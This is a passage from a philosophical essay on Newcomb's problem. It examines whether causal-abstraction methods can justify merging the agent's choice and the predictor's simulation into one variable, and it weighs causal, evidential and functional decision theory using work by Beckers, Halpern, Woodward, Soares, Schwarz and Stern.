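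*Causal Abstraction* gives a general recipe for testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm, and that recipe would also produce the partial map. An analyst runs the network on every input, records the values that each cluster takes, and translates only those. If K is the input here, she will record only the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the split pairs get no translation. She would reach this map without considering one-boxing. But the recipe assumes that she is interested only in values that some input can produce, and a two-boxer can question that assumption.

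Partial maps require care with one-run interventions, which set one output and leave the other to its usual causes. Suppose we set A to 1 and use Beckers and Halpern's rule to find the matching intervention on M, skipping the states that have no translation. S is also 1 in every remaining state, so the rule would pair setting A to 1 with setting M to 1. The agent's physical act would then count as setting both outputs, only because we skipped those states. The pairing would also predict the wrong payoff when K = 0, because setting A to 1 leaves the simulation's output at 0 and the agent gets nothing instead of $1,000,000.

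*Causal Abstraction* blocks this by giving no counterpart to any intervention that is consistent with an untranslated state. Taken strictly, though, that convention also gives no counterpart to doing nothing, which is consistent with every combination of values, including the split ones. Geiger and colleagues avoid both problems by allowing interventions only on whole clusters, which rules out setting A alone but still permits doing nothing and setting K.

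### One-run interventions and split settings

The merged model with two values has no place for one-run interventions or for split settings, but it loses them at different stages.

| Low-level intervention | Counterpart when M has four values | Counterpart when M has two values |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 and leave S alone | None | None |
| Set A to 0 and S to 1 | Set M to (0, 1) | None |
| Set A and S to 0 | Set M to (0, 0) | Set M to 0 |

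Once the analyst clusters A with S, an intervention on only one of them has no counterpart in the high-level model. Setting A to 0 fixes only part of a high-level variable, as setting voter 3's vote does, and K still determines S. Clustering therefore excludes these interventions without a separate decision by the analyst, and it doesn't remove any outcomes. If K = 1, setting A to 0 leads to the same state as setting A to 0 and S to 1, and the four-valued model includes that state.

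Merging the two outputs into one variable does lose any record of whether one influences the other. Suppose the predictor cheats. Her computer runs no simulation, but waits for the agent's choice, copies it and only then fills the box. The equation for S is now S := A, and everyone agrees that the agent should one-box. Setting A to 0 now always yields $1,000, whereas with an honest predictor and K = 1 it yields $1,001,000. Yet the two cases have the same high-level model, whether M has two values or four, because they differ only when someone sets one output without setting the other.

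Beckers and Halpern use two models to show the danger of choosing ω freely, and these models differ in much the same way. In one, the first of two variables causes the second. In the other, the two variables are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. They remark that the two models do, in a sense, work the same way under the allowed interventions.

A causal decision theorist can therefore object to the clustering itself. Her argument depends on the agent's act not influencing the prediction, and a model with one variable for both outputs cannot represent this. But clustering alone doesn't show that she is wrong to two-box, since the four-valued model still contains all four payoffs.

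Clustering does not remove the split settings, and removing them takes a further decision. The analyst can leave them without a translation, as above, or keep a total map and allow only synchronised interventions. As in the example of the blocs, the second method satisfies Beckers and Halpern's general definition of abstraction but not their definition of constructive abstraction. Either method removes the two middle rows of the payoff table. Without those rows, she cannot make the comparison between acts under the same prediction that the dominance argument relies on.

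Someone who argues for one-boxing by merging the agent's run (A) and the predictor's simulation (S) therefore needs two justifications. The first is a reason to put A and S in one cluster, which only rules out interventions on one run alone. The second is a reason to exclude settings where A and S differ, because the theory allows members of a cluster to have different values.

### Why the box keeps its own variable

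The earlier merged model had no variable for the box and let the payoff depend directly on M:

Y := 1,000,000 × M + 1,000 × (1 − M)

This gives the right payoff as long as nobody but the predictor changes the box's contents. But suppose K = 0, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and an accomplice then puts $1,000,000 in it. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Setting B is consistent with every combination of values of K, M and Y, so the matching rule pairs it with doing nothing, as it did with setting the mass of an object. Doing nothing gives the agent $1,000, not $1,001,000, so the agreement condition fails.

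*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that an analyst can safely drop a variable if it has no effects within the model or if no allowed intervention sets it. B affects the payoff, so only the second condition could apply. To use it, she would have to exclude all tampering with the box, in addition to the one-run interventions and the split settings. The story may give her grounds for that further exclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their own network could similarly combine the prediction and the contents of the box in a single node. That, too, is safe only if nobody changes the contents after the prediction.

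With B in the model, a two-boxer can still get $1,001,000 if an analyst sets M to 0 and B to 1,000,000. If she instead sets M to 1 and leaves B at 1,000,000, the payoff is $1,000,000. So when an intervention fixes the contents of the box, two-boxing is $1,000 better, as in the low-level model. One-boxing is better only if the agent sets M and lets B follow. CDT tells her to do this, because the contents of the box are an effect of M in the merged model.

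The merged model therefore still allows the box to be full when the agent takes both boxes. It rules out only the case where the box is full because the simulation's output differed from hers. If the analyst dropped B, the model would no longer include the $1,001,000 outcome, and merging the runs would seem to rule out more than it does.

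## What could justify ruling out cases in which the two runs differ?

A merged variable with two values leaves out the split settings, in which the agent's run and the predictor's simulation have different outputs. The strongest reason to leave them out would be that they are contradictory. A model of a room's temperature, for example, can leave out the case in which the room is at both 40°C and 50°F, because 40°C is 104°F. If "the agent takes both boxes and her simulation takes one" were a contradiction of this sort, an analyst could exclude it without taking a view on how the agent should choose.

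### Impossible combinations

Ordinary causal models have no way to mark a combination of values as impossible. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, illustrate the problem with a model that has variables for a patient's low-density cholesterol, high-density cholesterol and the total of the two. An analyst can intervene on all three at once, setting the parts to 120 and 70 and the total to 180, even though the parts add up to 190.

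Their remedy is a constraint set, which lists every complete state, including background conditions, that satisfies the constraints. The state after an intervention must satisfy the remaining equations and belong to this set. If no state does both, the intervention has no solution, and every claim about its result is trivially true.

Constraints require a further operation called disconnection. Suppose a model of heat stroke records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Background conditions determine the Celsius variable, a constraint ties the Fahrenheit variable to it, and the patient has heat stroke at 40°C or above. The temperature is now 35°C. If we set the Celsius variable to 40, the Fahrenheit variable follows and the patient has heat stroke. But if we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the model has no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35, which violates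 the constraint. We also have to disconnect the Celsius variable, which means deleting its equation so that only the constraint determines its value. The Celsius variable then becomes 40, and the patient has heat stroke.

Beckers and colleagues mention a constraint that two variables are either both positive or both negative, so an analyst can write A = S into the detailed model of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent's code leads to one-boxing (K = 1). Setting A to 0 and S to 1 then has no solution, as the one-boxer wants. Setting A to 0 alone has no solution either, because S still follows the code and equals 1. If the analyst also disconnects S from the code, the constraint makes S equal 0, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. Setting A to 1 gives her $1,000,000. One-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead, as it does in the merged model, even though A and S are still separate variables.

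This calculation gives a single payoff only because of the constraint. By one of the paper's axioms, disconnecting a variable amounts to trying each of its values in turn. So disconnecting S while setting A to 0 gives the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1), with the agent's output listed first. The constraint rules out (0, 1). Without it, the payoff could be either $1,000 or $1,001,000.

An analyst can also write an abstraction in this form by putting the variables of both models into one model and using the translation map as the constraint. If the map doesn't translate split pairs, in which A and S differ, the constraint excludes every state that contains one. The partial map and the constraint A = S are then two ways of writing the same exclusion, and neither justifies it.

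A = S differs from the temperature formula and the paper's other examples of constraints. Those examples are parts and wholes, units of measurement, mathematical relationships such as Cartesian and polar coordinates, and microscopic and macroscopic descriptions. In each of them, the variables describe one object, such as one patient's blood, one point on a plane or one sample of gas, whereas A and S describe two objects on two different days. A stray particle could flip the simulation's output without changing the agent's, but it could not make 120 and 70 add up to 180.

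### Can each run be set on its own?

A condition that the philosopher James Woodward places on causal models leads to the same answer. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, calls it independent manipulability, and other writers call it independent fixability. For any selection of a model's variables that omits at least one, independent interventions must be able to give the selected variables every combination of their values. These interventions must be at least metaphysically possible, but they need not be feasible in practice.

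The condition comes from the way interventionists test for direct causes. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, they change the first while holding the rest of the model fixed, which requires that the variables can be set separately. The condition also excludes dependencies that aren't causal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives an example that goes back to Lewis, in which Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she would not have said it loudly, but this is a matter of logic, and saying "hello" does not cause her to say it loudly. The paper concludes that the values of different variables should not represent logically related events.

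A and S pass this test. They are only some of the model's variables, which also include K, B and Y. Two technicians, one with access to the agent's brain and the other to the predictor's computer, could produce all four pairs of outputs. Cartwright (2001) denies that every causal system allows its effects to vary independently in this way. Even if she is right, the two runs in Newcomb's problem can vary independently because each has its own hardware.

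*Actual causation and the art of modeling* also warns against using too few variables. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and a model uses a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. This variable has no value for both rocks hitting or for neither, so we can't use it to consider independent interventions on the two hits. A two-valued M likewise has no value for cases in which the two runs differ.

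A one-boxer can reply that what is possible depends on what we hold fixed. McDonald calls this background a "modal profile", an account of how a situation could have varied while remaining, in some important sense, the same situation. Woodward refers to *assumed* relations of definition, logic, mathematics and the like, and McDonald takes "assumed" as a sign that Woodward has this dependence in mind. If the profile includes only faultless runs on the same input, the outputs of A and S have to match, so A and S are not distinct.

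That much is logically true, but it rules out more cases than the one-boxer wants. Suppose again that K = 1 and that each run has an independent 1% chance of departing from the code.

| Agent's output, simulation's output | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, one-box | Both runs followed the code | 98.01% |
| Two-box, one-box | Only the agent's run went wrong | 0.99% |
| One-box, two-box | Only the simulation went wrong | 0.99% |
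| Two-box, two-box | Both runs went wrong | 0.01% |

If we allow only faultless runs, we exclude the last row as well as the two middle ones, which leaves the agent with one possible outcome and nothing to compare it with. To exclude only the middle rows, we have to allow a double error but rule out single errors, which are 198 times as likely.

The same difficulty affects a weaker version of the argument. Some philosophers hold that a model should represent only "serious" possibilities, though McDonald describes this requirement as controversial. It would explain why we don't say that the Queen killed someone's houseplants by failing to water them. A one-boxer might say that a stray particle is no more serious a possibility than the Queen watering the plants. But if one stray particle is too far-fetched to consider, two particles that strike both runs and produce matching errors are even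 more far-fetched.

The analyst can instead keep the pair (0, 0) by treating it as the faultless output of different code. The remaining cases are then all faultless and differ in K. Setting M to 0 then means giving both the agent and the simulation two-boxing code. A causal decision theorist already agrees that such code leads to a worse result, but she denies that this determines what an agent should do once the box is filled.

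FDT's defenders want to hold the function fixed and suppose that its output is different. They represent this with a function-value node upstream of both runs, rather than by merging the runs. They also complain that the two-boxer imagines an impossible combination, but if hardware can fail, the combination is unlikely rather than impossible.

### What the agent can bring about

Beckers and colleagues describe disallowed interventions as ones that are not meaningful or that nobody can perform. An intervention that makes the two runs differ is meaningful, but perhaps the agent cannot perform it. She could consider only what she can bring about, like the campaign in the voting example, which could buy advertisements but not fill in ballots.

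The answer then depends on whether we describe her as controlling the movement of one body or as determining the output of an algorithm that runs in two places. If K = 1, these descriptions lead to different comparisons.

| What the agent controls | Allowed interventions | Payoff for one-boxing | Payoff for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Set A and leave S to its usual cause | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
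| The algorithm's output | Set A and S to the same value | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Neither list of interventions includes a split setting, which would give the two runs different values. But if the agent controls only one body, excluding split settings doesn't help, because setting A to 0 alone has the same result. She also cannot make the synchronised interventions that the merged model relies on, because she cannot affect the computer that ran the simulation yesterday. Her control therefore supports merging the two runs into one variable only if she determines the algorithm's output.

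There is a good case for ruling out cases in which the two runs differ, because an agent deliberates before she acts and no plan she forms will make the runs differ. Suppose she plans to one-box if she is the simulation and two-box if she is the real agent. The simulation has the same code and receives the same description of the boxes, so she cannot tell in either run which one she is, and the plan leads to the same act in both.

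A two-boxer can accept this and point out that, if K = 1, no plan of hers will produce two-boxing either. To consider two-boxing at all, she has to suppose that her output differs from the one her code determines. She can then argue that the simulation's output need not differ too, because the simulation ran yesterday and a departure in her brain today would not have affected it.

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) offers an exact way to state this disagreement. It defines the fixed set for a decision as the variables that take the same values whatever the person decides. Membership in the fixed set is a stronger condition than statistical independence, and it depends on the judgment of a particular decision maker. Two-boxers include S in the fixed set, while one-boxers exclude it.

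According to a proposition in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, anything a person can observe before committing to a decision is in that decision's fixed set. This seems to favor the two-boxer, because the predictor could have printed the simulation's answer and shown it to the agent before she chose. The one-boxer can answer that an agent who has read the printout has a different input from her simulation, so her run no longer repeats it. Under the definition, the two sides disagree about whether S is fixed, and the decision maker has to judge that herself.

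It can be unclear which variable a person has intervened on. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers the hours that someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so changing one means changing at least one other. If a person exercises more and works less, *Phenomenological Causality* raises the possibility that whether she has intervened on her exercise depends on her intention. Intention would give an awkward answer in Newcomb's problem, since most people who reach for a box intend to move only their own hands. Newcomb's problem also has no fixed total, like the 24 hours, that forces the simulation's output to change when the agent's does.

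*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) argues that many of the coarse variables researchers typically encounter lack a well-defined intervention, even if every sufficiently fine-grained variable has one. "The output of the agent's algorithm" may be one of these coarse variables. If so, that would count against intervening on M, because A and S are the fine-grained variables here and each has a clear intervention.

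The one-boxer can find better support in Woodward's work on mental causation. An intervention that relieves someone's pain must also change her brain, because the pain depends on what her brain is doing. Some philosophers conclude that only the brain state has effects, since we cannot change the pain while holding the brain fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously changes its lower-level realizer in a way consistent with the upper-level change. By the same reasoning, someone who sets M changes A and S together, and insisting on holding S fixed would be a mistake.

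This is a sound defense of M as a variable that an intervention can set, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice sets it. Pain cannot change without some change in the brain, whereas the agent can take both boxes without any change in the simulation. We can use Woodward's advice to work out what happens to S if she intervenes on M, but a two-boxer thinks that she intervenes on A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a standard complaint against theories that define causation in terms of manipulation, which is that manipulating a variable already means causing it to change. A list of what the agent can manipulate therefore depends on a prior view about what her choice affects. A one-boxer who starts from the premise that the agent controls the algorithm's output can be accused of circularity, but a two-boxer also makes an assumption by starting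 from the premise that she controls only one body.

### Details that leak across the boundary

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth tries to avoid such assumptions by asking where we can draw an agent's boundary before asking what the agent should do. He tests whether separate components are independent given their high-level variables. This is a practical substitute for a more general test, which is whether the detailed and coarse models give the same answers to some class of queries.

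In the comments, Wentworth explains how to check two stars for independence. An astronomer uses the details of one star to work out its mass, position and momentum, uses these to predict the same quantities for the other star, and then infers what she can about the other star's details. Her inferences should match those she would draw directly from the first star's details. If the flares on one star helped her predict the flares on the other, the usual abstraction would have failed.

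Two runs of the same source code fail this check unless a single boundary encloses them both. Wentworth compares them to two organisms of the same species, where one's genome carries information about the other's.

He admits two gaps in the argument. One is why shared internal details should matter when only the outputs affect the payoff. He suggests that if the agent must treat her own behavior as unknown, she may learn about a correlation between the outputs from a known correlation between the details, but he calls this answer hand-wavy. When a reader questioned him, he repeated that a boundary around one run leaks, but said it is not clear why the agents themselves would care if the leak doesn't affect the outcome.

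The other gap concerns convergent evolution, since two programs might come to compute the same function by entirely different routes, with no shared details to leak. Wentworth defers to his colleague Abram's argument that decision theory should be concerned with agents whose behavior is correlated for a reason, not with those that just happen to have the same code. That answer would separate Wentworth's approach from FDT, which links calculators built by humans and by aliens simply because both add.

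Another reader asked why it should matter to a calculation of the sun's path if two distant stars happened to be identical. Wentworth replied that an abstraction has to work for a whole class of queries, and that only a systematic correlation breaks it, not a chance resemblance. This seems right, but it limits what the argument can show about Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer asks what would be in the opaque box if the agent took both boxes. She needs only the simulation's output to answer this, and the code K already determines that output, so the shared details add nothing.

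Even if the leak did matter, it would only justify putting A and S inside one boundary, not discarding any of their combinations. Two thermometers in the same room have correlated readings, and a boundary around one leaves out information about the other. We can still ask what would happen if someone held a match under one of them. A single variable for both thermometers would therefore need values for the cases in which they disagree, just as the four-valued M has values for the cases in which A and S differ.

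Wentworth could reply that his boundary contains an *agent*, something whose output maximizes an objective. A run disrupted by a stray particle no longer fits that description, so a pair with different outputs would fall outside the abstraction. But unless the options are tied, only one output maximizes the objective, so the description would also exclude one of the matching pairs. The same problem arose when we allowed only faultless runs.

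Wentworth makes a weaker claim in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which presents abstraction as the key to understanding agents that are part of their environment. He requires that hypothetical changes in an agent's model correspond to changes in the world, and that the agent can recognize which of them correspond to her own computations and actions. He leaves the question of how she should handle copies of herself to decision theory, which would build on a theory of abstraction.

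### Which run is the agent?

One commenter on Wentworth's argument suggests first asking which part of the world "you" refers to in a decision problem, because it may already cover both runs. Decision problems are first-personal, the commenter says, because they describe a situation in which "you" are in a room and must choose, whereas Wentworth's boundaries relate one third-person description to another.

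Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, holds a view of this kind. Suppose two exact physical copies of a person are in rooms so alike that they will have the same experiences for as long as the problem lasts. Soares thinks that beyond the physical facts about the two rooms, there is no further fact about which copy is really her. He compares this to a quantum coin that she has tossed but not yet looked at. She will become one person who sees heads and another who sees tails, and it makes no sense to ask which of them she is now. On this view she is a pattern, and when she acts, every body that carries the pattern moves.

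If the agent is both runs, merging A and S is justified without any appeal to payoffs. Her act would then consist of both outputs, so intervening on it, as CDT requires, would mean setting A and S together. Her influence over a distant copy would need no special explanation, because she would be that copy too.

Soares does not apply the claim about persons to every predictor, though. He distinguishes a whole mind from the much smaller algorithm that makes a particular decision. A predictor may know whether someone will one-box without knowing what picture she would draw, because it needs to reproduce only the part of her mind that makes that choice. In that case, Soares says, he does not control the past, but his decision procedure controls what comes after each of its runs, including the earlier run that the predictor consulted. The simulation in Newcomb's problem may well be of this limited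 kind. If so, saying that "the agent" is both runs requires identifying her with her algorithm, which a person who thinks of herself as a whole human being need not do. Soares accepts that the matter may come down to how we define "you", and argues that his definition best preserves the word's use when someone has copies.

It also doesn't follow from "no fact makes her this run" that "she is both runs". The word "she" might not refer determinately to either one. Or she might be one of them without being able to tell which, and a model of her situation would then still need two variables. Soares's symmetry argument targets this last possibility, but the symmetry is imperfect in Newcomb's problem. One run takes place in a brain and the other in a computer, and only the first ends with a person taking the money home.

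Even if the agent is both runs, that alone does not guarantee that their outputs match. A person can raise one hand and lower the other, though both belong to her, because she can send them different commands. The agent cannot plan different outputs for the two runs, because they have the same code and input, and nothing in either run indicates which one it is. Identity therefore explains why both outputs belong to her act, and the limits on what she can plan explain why she cannot choose to make them differ. Together these explanations make a better case than either does alone. A stray particle could still make the runs differ, but on this view that would be something that happened to her and not one of her options.

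The argument for ruling out such cases is most persuasive in the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the twins are exact copies in identical rooms. Each twin faces the same payoffs, and nothing in either room marks its occupant as the original. A two-boxer who would defect there has to hold that she is one particular twin, although she could know every physical fact about both rooms without learning which twin she is.

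## Does ruling them out assume that one-boxing is right?

The most promising grounds for excluding split settings depend on the idea that the agent controls the output of both runs, which a two-boxer denies. She may suspect that anyone who excludes these settings has already decided in favor of one-boxing. She can support the suspicion by pointing to what her own argument needs:

1. The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the two acts while the prediction stays the same.
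2. If the act changes and the prediction does not, the two runs have different outputs on one side of the comparison.
3. The merged model leaves out exactly the states in which the two runs have different outputs.
4. Nobody can therefore state the dominance argument in the merged model, so the model cannot show that the argument is wrong.

Each comparison uses one payoff from a split state, which is $1,001,000 if the simulation one-boxed and $0 if it two-boxed. Merging the variables removes these two payoffs and leaves $1,000,000 and $1,000, which belong to different comparisons.

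Less of the argument is left when the agent has more options. In a problem that Soares and Levinstein call Death on Olympus, Death is a perfect predictor who has already chosen where to meet the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus. She dies if Death is where she goes and lives forever if he isn't. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods afterward. Her payoffs in dollars, after the cost of the climb, are as follows.

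| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus pays less than either city wherever Death is, so CDT rules it out. Suppose Death made his prediction by running the agent's algorithm. Merging the two outputs into one variable leaves only the cells in which the agent and Death meet. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so climbing Olympus is best. Only two of the six cells needed to compare Aleppo with Olympus remain, and they are in different columns, so the two options can no longer be compared column by column. Soares and Levinstein present the case as a counterexample to CDT, because an agent who follows it is sure to die with nothing when she could have had $500. A causal decision theorist can reply that anyone who meets Death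 on Olympus would have lived if she had gone to either city.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong even by a two-boxer's standards. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with one column for passing and one for failing, and finds that not studying is better in both. Her reasoning fails because the columns of such a table must be independent of the acts, and whether she passes depends on whether she studies. A two-boxer thinks the prediction meets this requirement because her act has no effect on it, while a one-boxer thinks it does not because the prediction comes from the same algorithm as the act.

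But we can correct the student without deleting the cell in which she passes without studying, by pointing out that this outcome is possible but less likely than passing after studying. EDT treats Newcomb's problem the same way. It keeps all four outcomes, gives the split outcome for each act a 1% chance, and still recommends one-boxing. A one-boxer can therefore dispute the dominance argument in a model where that argument can be stated, and merging the two variables makes this harder.

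The charge needs one correction. The merged model keeps a separate variable for the box, and if someone fixes the contents by hand, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as the dominance argument says. But the model cannot express the two-boxer's claim of independence, which is that the contents stay the same when she changes her act and nobody touches the box. Stating that claim requires changing the agent's output without changing the simulation's. In the merged model, the shared output M affects the box, so a two-boxer who holds the contents fixed seems to repeat the student's mistake, but only because the analyst has combined her output with the simulation's.

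### When causation and independence look the same

The example in which Beckers and Halpern show the danger of choosing ω freely gives the charge some technical support. It has two models, each with variables X1 and X2 that take the values 0 and 1, and background conditions U1 and U2. In the first model, X1 causes X2:

X1 := U1
X2 := X1

In the second, the variables are independent:

X1 := U1
X2 := U2

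The allowed interventions set only X1 in the first model, and set X1 and X2 to the same value in the second. The translation map leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs setting X1 to a value in the first model with setting both variables to that value in the second. Paired interventions lead to the same state, which is (1, 1) when the value is 1 and (0, 0) when it is 0. Under a loose definition, each model therefore counts as a transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal relationship.

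Let X1 be the agent's output and X2 the prediction. The first model describes the cheating predictor, who copies the agent's act. The second describes an honest predictor but allows only synchronised interventions. An analyst who considered only such interventions would treat the two predictors alike, and two-boxers see the same error in the merged model.

The difference is even harder to detect in Newcomb's problem than in the example. Neither list of interventions in the example includes doing nothing. Adding it to both would distinguish the models, because with U1 = 1 and U2 = 0 the second model produces (1, 0), which the first can never produce without an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's code determines both outputs, so an honest predictor and a copying one both produce matching outputs when nobody intervenes. To tell the two predictors apart, an analyst has to set the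 agent's output alone to something other than what her code gives, which results in a split state if the predictor is honest.

Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to ω. If τ leaves every state unchanged, setting X1 should correspond to setting X1, not to setting both variables. Their stricter definition ensures this by requiring ω to be derived from τ. Setting X1 to 1 is consistent with the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the only intervention on the other model that is consistent with exactly those states is also setting X1 to 1. X2 then follows X1 in the first model but not in the second, so the models disagree.

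This repair works only if τ is defined for every combination of values. If τ leaves out (0, 1) and (1, 0), the rule again pairs setting X1 with setting both variables, just as it paired setting the agent's output with setting M. The restriction to whole clusters from Geiger and colleagues prevents this, but a merged model that follows it gives no answer about the agent's physical act. Giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, but a one-boxer then can't use the model to show what would follow if only the agent's output changed.

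There is sometimes a good reason to restrict interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a high-level model that records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The upper-left quarter belongs to both halves, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count restricts the other, and no low-level intervention corresponds to setting one count alone. Beckers and Halpern accept an abstraction that allows interventions only on both counts together. An analyst would need this restriction whatever she hoped to prove, because the two halves overlap. A one-boxer needs a different reason to restrict interventions, since the agent's brain and the predictor's computer do not overlap.

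### A perfect predictor who makes a mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares make the opposite charge, that CDT relies on impossible interventions. They imagine Carl, a CDT agent who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box, Carl imagines a different choice but the same contents, and answers that he would have left with nothing. But then the perfect predictor would have been wrong. In Carl's hypotheticals, they write, such predictors "inexplicably falter exactly when Carl makes his current decision". If they are right, a model without split states omits only cases that the two-boxer should never have considered.

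They support this with versions of a problem called Death in Damascus, in which the agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo and survives only if Death is in the other city. In a simple version that Soares and Levinstein present and credit to Arif Ahmed, survival is worth $1,000, travel is free, and someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it raises her chance of surviving from zero to 50%.

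Let *q* be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × *q*, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 after its $1 price. She turns it down because her CDT calculation includes the states in which she and Death are in different cities, although she is sure that those states will not occur unless she buys the coin. If she left them out, each city would be worth nothing and she would buy the coin.

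This is better evidence for the one-boxer than Newcomb's problem itself, because refusing the coin looks like a mistake even to people inclined to take both boxes. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. The case also does not require deleting the split states, because EDT includes them, gives them zero probability when the agent chooses a city without the coin, and also recommends buying the coin.

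An impossible hypothetical does not always lead to bad advice, either. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, an infallible predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. Suppose Carl has termites, gets the letter and refuses to pay. He thinks that if he had paid, he would still have had the letter and the termites, which means that the predictor would have made a mistake. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that refusing is right, since paying does nothing about termites. So they cannot reject his reasoning in Newcomb's problem only because it includes a predictor's error.

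A causal decision theorist can also reply that interventions routinely break correlations. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favors CDT, gives an example in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. People who take a certain substance get a disease less often, but perhaps only because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise more. To test this, researchers give the substance to some people and a placebo to others, which breaks the link between taking it and being health-conscious. If it were a mistake to consider combinations that do not normally occur, every such trial would be mistaken.

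Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to preserve the correlation between act and prediction even though they would break others, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion case. Their reason is subjunctive dependence, which links the act to the prediction but not to the lesion. A two-boxer does not accept that subjunctive dependence determines what she should hold fixed. The objection that CDT considers impossible interventions depends on FDT's view of control, much as the dominance argument depends on CDT's.

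The word "impossible" also fits badly, since a fallible predictor or a hardware fault can produce a split state. FDT's own hypotheticals, by contrast, suppose a mathematical falsehood. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that mathematicians who reason from a false assumption accept whatever follows from it, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's hypotheticals worked like that, supposing that the function outputs "two-box" would imply both that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The merged model at least avoids this, because setting M changes the outputs of two machines without supposing anything mathematically false.

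Schwarz also appeals to ordinary English. Suppose the opaque box is empty and nothing the agent does can change that. If we ask what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer is an empty box. He accepts that when the predictor is highly reliable, English also allows the question to be read so that she would get a million, because the prediction would have been different. On a related case about blackmail, Schwarz writes that neither he nor FDT's defenders can prove their judgment "from neutral premises".

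### Is a decision an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, offer a way to make the dispute depend less on such judgments. On their account, causal and evidential decision theorists can use the same formula, which weights each outcome by its probability given some event, but they use different events. An evidential decision theorist uses the act itself, which is evidence about the box. A causal decision theorist uses an intervention that brings the act about. The intervention is independent of whatever led to the prediction, so it is not evidence about the box.

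The philosopher Reuben Stern quotes them in *Decision and Intervention* as saying that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". It depends on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, concludes from their work that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions, and extends the approach to agents who get information from crystal balls or time travelers.

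If Meek and Glymour are right, the question about split settings is partly factual, because a decision that intervenes on the agent's output can separate it from the simulation's output. Stern argues in *The Chances of Choices* that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no reason to believe that she is intervening. The predictor could not foresee her choice if she were, but she knows that it reliably foresees the choices of people in her position, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

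Stern also suggests that the two-boxer could reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the two-boxer should choose as if she were intervening, even if she is confident that she is not. This is consistent, but the advice to take both boxes is then for a situation she believes she is not in.

Treating a decision as an intervention also does not guarantee CDT's answer. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists, Jim and Kim. One of them is right about the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, but we do not know which. Jim puts each chance at 80% and Kim puts each at 40%, and they agree that the two events are independent. If we trust them equally, the probability of bad air is 60%. If it then rains in New Orleans, Jim becomes twice as credible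 as Kim, and the probability of bad air rises to about 67%, although the rain has no effect on Shanghai. An agent's intervention could likewise be evidence about a prediction that it does not affect.

Stern responds by adding conditions on genuine choice. "Chance transparency" requires the agent to be certain, while deliberating, how likely she is to choose each option. The more demanding "chance indifference" requires all her options to be equally likely. A deterministic agent fails chance indifference because her code gives one option a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. She satisfies chance transparency only if she already knows what she will do. The case for merging is strongest when a deterministic agent faces a perfect simulation, but on Stern's view such an agent has no genuine choice if she is still undecided. Stern accepts that readers may find the conditions too demanding,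 and says that rejecting them could begin a new argument against CDT.

Schwarz thinks that decision theory should not require interventions. He points out in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* that if an agent's dispositions fully determine her act, nothing in the model can serve as an intervention, yet she still has to choose. Robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks that they are free from causes. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles, by contrast, could count as interventions in the technical sense, but she does not control them.

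These objections also apply to a one-boxer who relies on merging. She bases her recommendation on an intervention on M, which replaces the equation M := K, where K is the agent's code. If decisions are not interventions, M follows the code, and she is no more entitled to set M than a two-boxer is to set the agent's output. She can still recommend one-boxing, as EDT does, because it is good evidence of a full box, but she doesn't need a merged variable for that. If decisions are interventions, she has to explain why they change both outputs. A fluctuation in the agent's muscles could change the agent's output, but changing M would also require a matching disturbance in the predictor's computer the day before.

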